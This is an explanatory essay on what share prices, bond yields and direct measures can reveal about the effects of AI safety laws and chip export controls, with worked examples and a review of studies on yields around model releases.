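Some of the outcomes that AI safety laws aim to prevent would leave nobody alive to spend money. At the opposite extreme, AI might make everyone so rich that an extra dollar hardly matters. Investors have no reason to pay for income they would receive in either future. If q is the probability of such an outcome, and A is what an asset would be worth if money were certain to keep its value, the asset's price is:

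P = (1 − q)A

If a law cuts q from 2% to 1%, the price of every long-lived asset rises by about 1%, and so does the stock index. For a developer with a beta of 1, the market model predicts the same 1% gain, so the abnormal return is zero. With a beta of 1.8, the model predicts 1.8%, so the abnormal return is −0.8%, as if the law had harmed the company. An event study therefore removes the benefit that matters most. An analyst could look for that benefit in the index itself, but the index often moves by 1% in a day for other reasons.

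### Developers with and without listed shares

Until recently, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, 2026), but it now expects to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

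Anthropic's listing lets an analyst directly observe how investors value a leading developer, but she will have to wait for enough price history. The usual estimation period is about a year, and Anthropic's shares will have traded for only about 30 days when New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

For OpenAI, the analyst has to use the share prices of companies that own part of it, which dilutes any reaction. Suppose a company worth $3 trillion owns a quarter of a developer worth $1.25 trillion. The stake makes up about 10% of the owner's value, so a law that cuts the developer's value by 5% cuts the owner's by only 0.5%. Private fundraising doesn't help much either. OpenAI's target valuation fell from at least $1.4 trillion in September 2026 to $1.25 trillion by December, but too much happened in between to attribute the fall to any one policy.

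### Four policies and their price moves

The table gives four invented policies. The large developer and the chip supplier are each worth $1 trillion.

| Policy | Expected price move | Effect on risk or on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Law makes developers protect their models from theft | Large developer: −0.01% | Halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe |
| Law requires an expensive licence but no useful tests | Large developer: +3% | None |
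| Control on a chip that the target can replace at home | Supplier: −10% | Target loses 3% of its computing power |
| Control on a scarce chip with no good substitute | Supplier: about 0 | Target loses 40% of its computing power |

Protecting models from theft costs the large developer $100 million, far too little for an event study to detect. If the law lowers the yearly chance of a theft that leads to catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, it does a great deal of good that share prices won't reflect.

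Suppose a licence to develop AI models costs a large developer 1% of its value. Smaller rivals can't afford the licence, and the customers they lose add 4% to the large developer's value, so its shares rise 3%. The surviving models are as dangerous as before. Investors are responding to reduced competition, but a newspaper might report the rise as support for responsible regulation.

As in the earlier example of a chip designer, a supplier's loss from a control can be very different from the target's. The supplier of the replaceable chip loses a tenth of its profit, while the target switches to domestic chips. Anyone who judged the control by the damage to American shares would still call it severe.

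The supplier of the scarce chip sells the units the target would have bought to other customers, so investors are right to ignore the announcement, even though the target has to train smaller models or wait longer to train large ones.

Slowing the target doesn't necessarily make AI safer, however. When the supplier resells the scarce chips, the world has as much computing power as before, and competing developers have more of it. Risk may fall if those developers use their larger lead to test models more carefully, or rise if they use the extra chips to build more dangerous models sooner. Even a perfect measure of denial wouldn't show whether risk had risen or fallen.

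### Reading beliefs about AI from interest rates

Extinction or explosive growth would affect everyone, so some economists have looked for signs of either in government bonds, whose payments don't depend on any company's profit. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that investors who expected either outcome soon would drive up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. They later developed the argument in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

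Their starting point is a standard equation called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth of consumption. ρ measures how much people discount the future, including their chance of dying before it arrives, and σ measures how much they want to keep their consumption steady over time. People have less reason to save if they expect to become rich or die soon, so borrowers have to offer them a higher rate. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, an increase in expected growth from 2% to 30% a year raises the real rate from 3% to 31%.

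Actual rates were far lower. At the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, the 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors were rejecting the idea that transformative AI would arrive within ten years. Either investors were right, or they were wrong and anyone who recognized this could make a lot of money by betting on higher rates. We can't tell which from the bond prices, which reflect what investors believed before most of the AI progress since ChatGPT's release.

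Chow and colleagues support the link between growth and interest rates with inflation-linked bonds from four countries and surveys of inflation forecasts covering 89 countries. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth. But none of these countries grew at close to 30% a year, so the prediction for transformative AI rests mainly on theory.

There is less evidence on human extinction because it has no precedent, so Chow and colleagues rely on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their expected lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies show that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but people who fear a disaster for everyone may still plan for the futures in which they survive. The prospect of a disaster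 that destroys wealth without killing everyone should lower interest rates rather than raise them, because people save to prepare for it.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also questions the theory about economic growth, objecting that growth "is not really one thing". If AI mostly creates new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar may remain valuable to them even when they are much richer. They would then have less reason to spend their savings now, and interest rates might hardly move.

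### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) examines how the yields of ordinary and inflation-linked US government bonds changed when major AI models were released. It uses 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it today and keeps it until it matures.

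Yields fell around the model releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if the releases had made investors expect faster growth or extinction. The fall usually began in the two or three weeks before a release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

To check whether chance could explain the fall, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 random sets of dates, matching the number of releases in each year. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the fall was significant for a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release (p = 0.039) but not for one of 30 (p = 0.132). A second test, which kept the release dates and shifted the yields in time, gave higher p-values of 0.080 and 0.150.

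They also used Metaculus forecasts to separate good news about AI progress from bad. Forecasters moved their median date for general AI closer around 17 of the releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 (p = 0.007 in the shorter window). That makes coincidence less likely, though it's unclear why yields didn't rise when progress disappointed.

In the simplest economic model, these falls imply that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless abundance) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 points, so investors would have had to start with an annual chance of at least 2.9%, or about 59% over 30 years. That is hard to reconcile with a real interest rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022, because under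 the Ramsey rule the chance of extinction alone could have pushed the rate higher.

Andrews and Farboodi offer further evidence against this reading. When two bonds mature on the same date, dividing one price by the other cancels the factor (1 − q), so the ratio depends only on futures in which money still matters. At longer maturities, the ratio of ordinary to inflation-linked bond prices rose around the releases, so a change in q can't be the whole explanation.

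Other explanations involve who gains from AI. If the gains go to wealthy people who save most of their income, they may buy more bonds and push yields down. Workers who expect AI to reduce their wages may also save more. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University, whose model has the safe interest rate falling to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. But an earlier paper by Maresca, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), uses a different model, in which households compete to be wealthy when AI arrives and this pushes rates up to between 10% and 16% beforehand. Because the theories differ so much, there is no agreed way to interpret a rise or fall in yields.

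Economists also disagree about the basic finding. Nearly all the releases that Andrews and Farboodi first studied were closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) added models that anyone can download, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open releases. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 around open ones. The pooled effect across all 47 was close to zero.

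Björkegren found no comparable difference between strong and weak models, between Chinese and other open models, or between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast closer and those that moved it away. The last result conflicts with that of Andrews and Farboodi, who report that their findings hold when they add releases from Meta and DeepSeek, which were open. Investors may think open models spread the gains more widely or require more borrowing. But there are so few releases, and so many ways to divide them, that some of these patterns could easily be due to chance.

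We could still learn something about AI policy from bond yields that we can't learn from share prices, because yields respond to dangers that threaten every company at once. In Andrews and Farboodi's study, neither Nvidia's shares nor the S&P 500 showed a lasting reaction to the same releases. Chow and colleagues point out that a chipmaker's high share price can only reflect hopes that AI will go well, while interest rates should also respond to the risk of extinction.

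Using yields to judge a single law would be very difficult, however. If the 30-year real yield ordinarily moves by 0.06 percentage points a day, a law has to move it by about 0.12 points for the effect to be statistically significant. Under the Ramsey rule, that means cutting the annual chance of extinction by 0.12 points, or the chance over 30 years by about 3.5 points. Few laws could plausibly do that. Even if yields fell that far, the reason might be that investors expected the law to slow economic growth, which would also lower yields.

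### When officials watch share prices

Share prices are also harder to interpret if officials react to them. Suppose officials plan to soften any chip control that would cost a supplier more than 6% of its value, and that softening removes two-thirds of the cost. If they announce a control that would cost 4%, they leave it unchanged and the supplier's shares fall 4%. If they announce one that would cost 12%, investors who foresee the softening also push the shares down only 4%. An analyst who sees the fall can't tell whether the control is mild and will last, or severe and soon to be weakened.

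*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) develops the theory of this problem. In one example, a company's directors may replace its chief executive. A middling share price could mean that he is adequate, or that he is so bad that investors expect the directors to remove him.

If officials rely on the share price alone, there may be no price at which investors' expectations prove right. Suppose the full control would lower the share price by 12%, and officials will soften it only if the shares fall by more than 6%. If investors expect officials to soften the control, the shares fall 4% and officials do nothing. If investors expect officials to do nothing, the shares fall 12% and officials step in. Investors are wrong in both cases. Goldstein described the same problem to Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's online journal, using the example of a troubled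 bank. The bank's share price rises because investors expect a rescue, which removes the regulators' reason to carry one out.

Defenders of market prices reply that prices still combine knowledge that no official has. A chip distributor knows how many orders it has lost, and an engineer knows how hard it is to rewrite software for a different chip. When such people trade, prices begin to reflect what they know. Bond and colleagues cite a well-known study suggesting that orange juice futures predicted the weather better than the National Weather Service.

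Whether officials can use that knowledge depends on how much they already know. In the example, they need to distinguish a cost of 4% from one of 12%. If their own estimate is always within 3 percentage points of the truth, an estimate of 10% rules out the lower figure, and they can then infer from the price that the cost is exactly 12%. If their estimate can be wrong by 5 points, an estimate of 8% fits both figures. Bond and colleagues show that moderately informed officials may misread prices and intervene too much or too little, while poorly informed ones can't learn from prices at all. It is therefore a mistake for an agency to cut spending on analysts and rely on the stock market instead.

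Share prices remain easy to interpret if the official response to a problem adds to shareholders' losses. For example, if a regulator suspends sales of any model with serious faults, the faults and the suspension both lower the developer's share price, so a lower price always means worse faults.

Officials can also look at more than one price. In the earlier example, a prediction market on whether they will soften the control would show which estimate is right. If the implied chance is near 100%, the control would have cost 12% at full strength, and if it is near zero, the cost is 4%. Publishing what officials already know also helps investors predict the response more accurately.

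Traders have no financial incentive to collect information about safety for its own sake. An engineer who learns that a model could help someone build a weapon can profit from trading on that knowledge only if the danger will eventually cost the developer money. Prices combine many people's knowledge about profit, but they include knowledge about harm only where the harm affects profit.

### Measuring the effect on safety

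An analyst who wants to know whether a policy makes AI safer or keeps technology from its target should measure those outcomes directly, though each measure has weaknesses.

| Measure | What an effective policy should change | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power available to targets | It falls compared with what they would have had | Smuggled and rented chips are hard to count |
| Capability gap | Targets take longer to match a given model | The gap also shrinks if the leader slows down |
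| Safety tests and delayed releases | Developers find and fix more dangerous faults | Developers may run only the tests they expect to pass |
| Incident reports | Serious incidents become rarer | Better reporting can make them seem more common |

Figures on China's computing power are still poor, so the capability gap may be the more practical measure for judging export controls. An analyst can count the months between a leading American model first reaching a given score and a Chinese model matching it. For the scores, Björkegren used ratings from LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. Those ratings measure which models people like, but two models with similar ratings could differ greatly in their ability to plan a cyberattack.

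Incident reports are easy to misread because the share of incidents that developers report can change. Suppose developers have 40 serious incidents a year and report 10 of them. A new law halves the number of incidents to 20 and makes developers report 90% of them. The number of reports rises from 10 to 18, and the law looks like a failure. Regular audits could help by showing what share of incidents developers report.

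The worst incidents are too rare for an analyst to judge a law by counting them. If a law cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of ten years without one rises only from about 90% to 95%, so a decade without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the law had worked. The analyst has to assess precautions instead, for example by checking whether outside testers can still steal a model or get dangerous instructions from it.

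### Reporting a market reaction

A report of a market reaction should name the firm, the outcome investors were forecasting and the period the forecast covers. It should also state the assumed probability of the policy before the announcement. For Nvidia's H20 chip, a beta of 1.8 gave an abnormal return of −2.9%. If investors had given the licence requirement a 20% chance beforehand, the full effect is −2.9% ÷ 0.8, or −3.6%. Daily noise of 2% puts the margin of error at about 5 points. Ignoring Nvidia's debt, and assuming that the loss is permanent and that no other news moved the shares, an analyst could write:

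If investors had given the H20 licence requirement a 20% chance beforehand, Nvidia's abnormal return on 16 April 2025 suggests that they expected it to lower the company's profit by about 3.6% (plus or minus 5 percentage points) in every future year.
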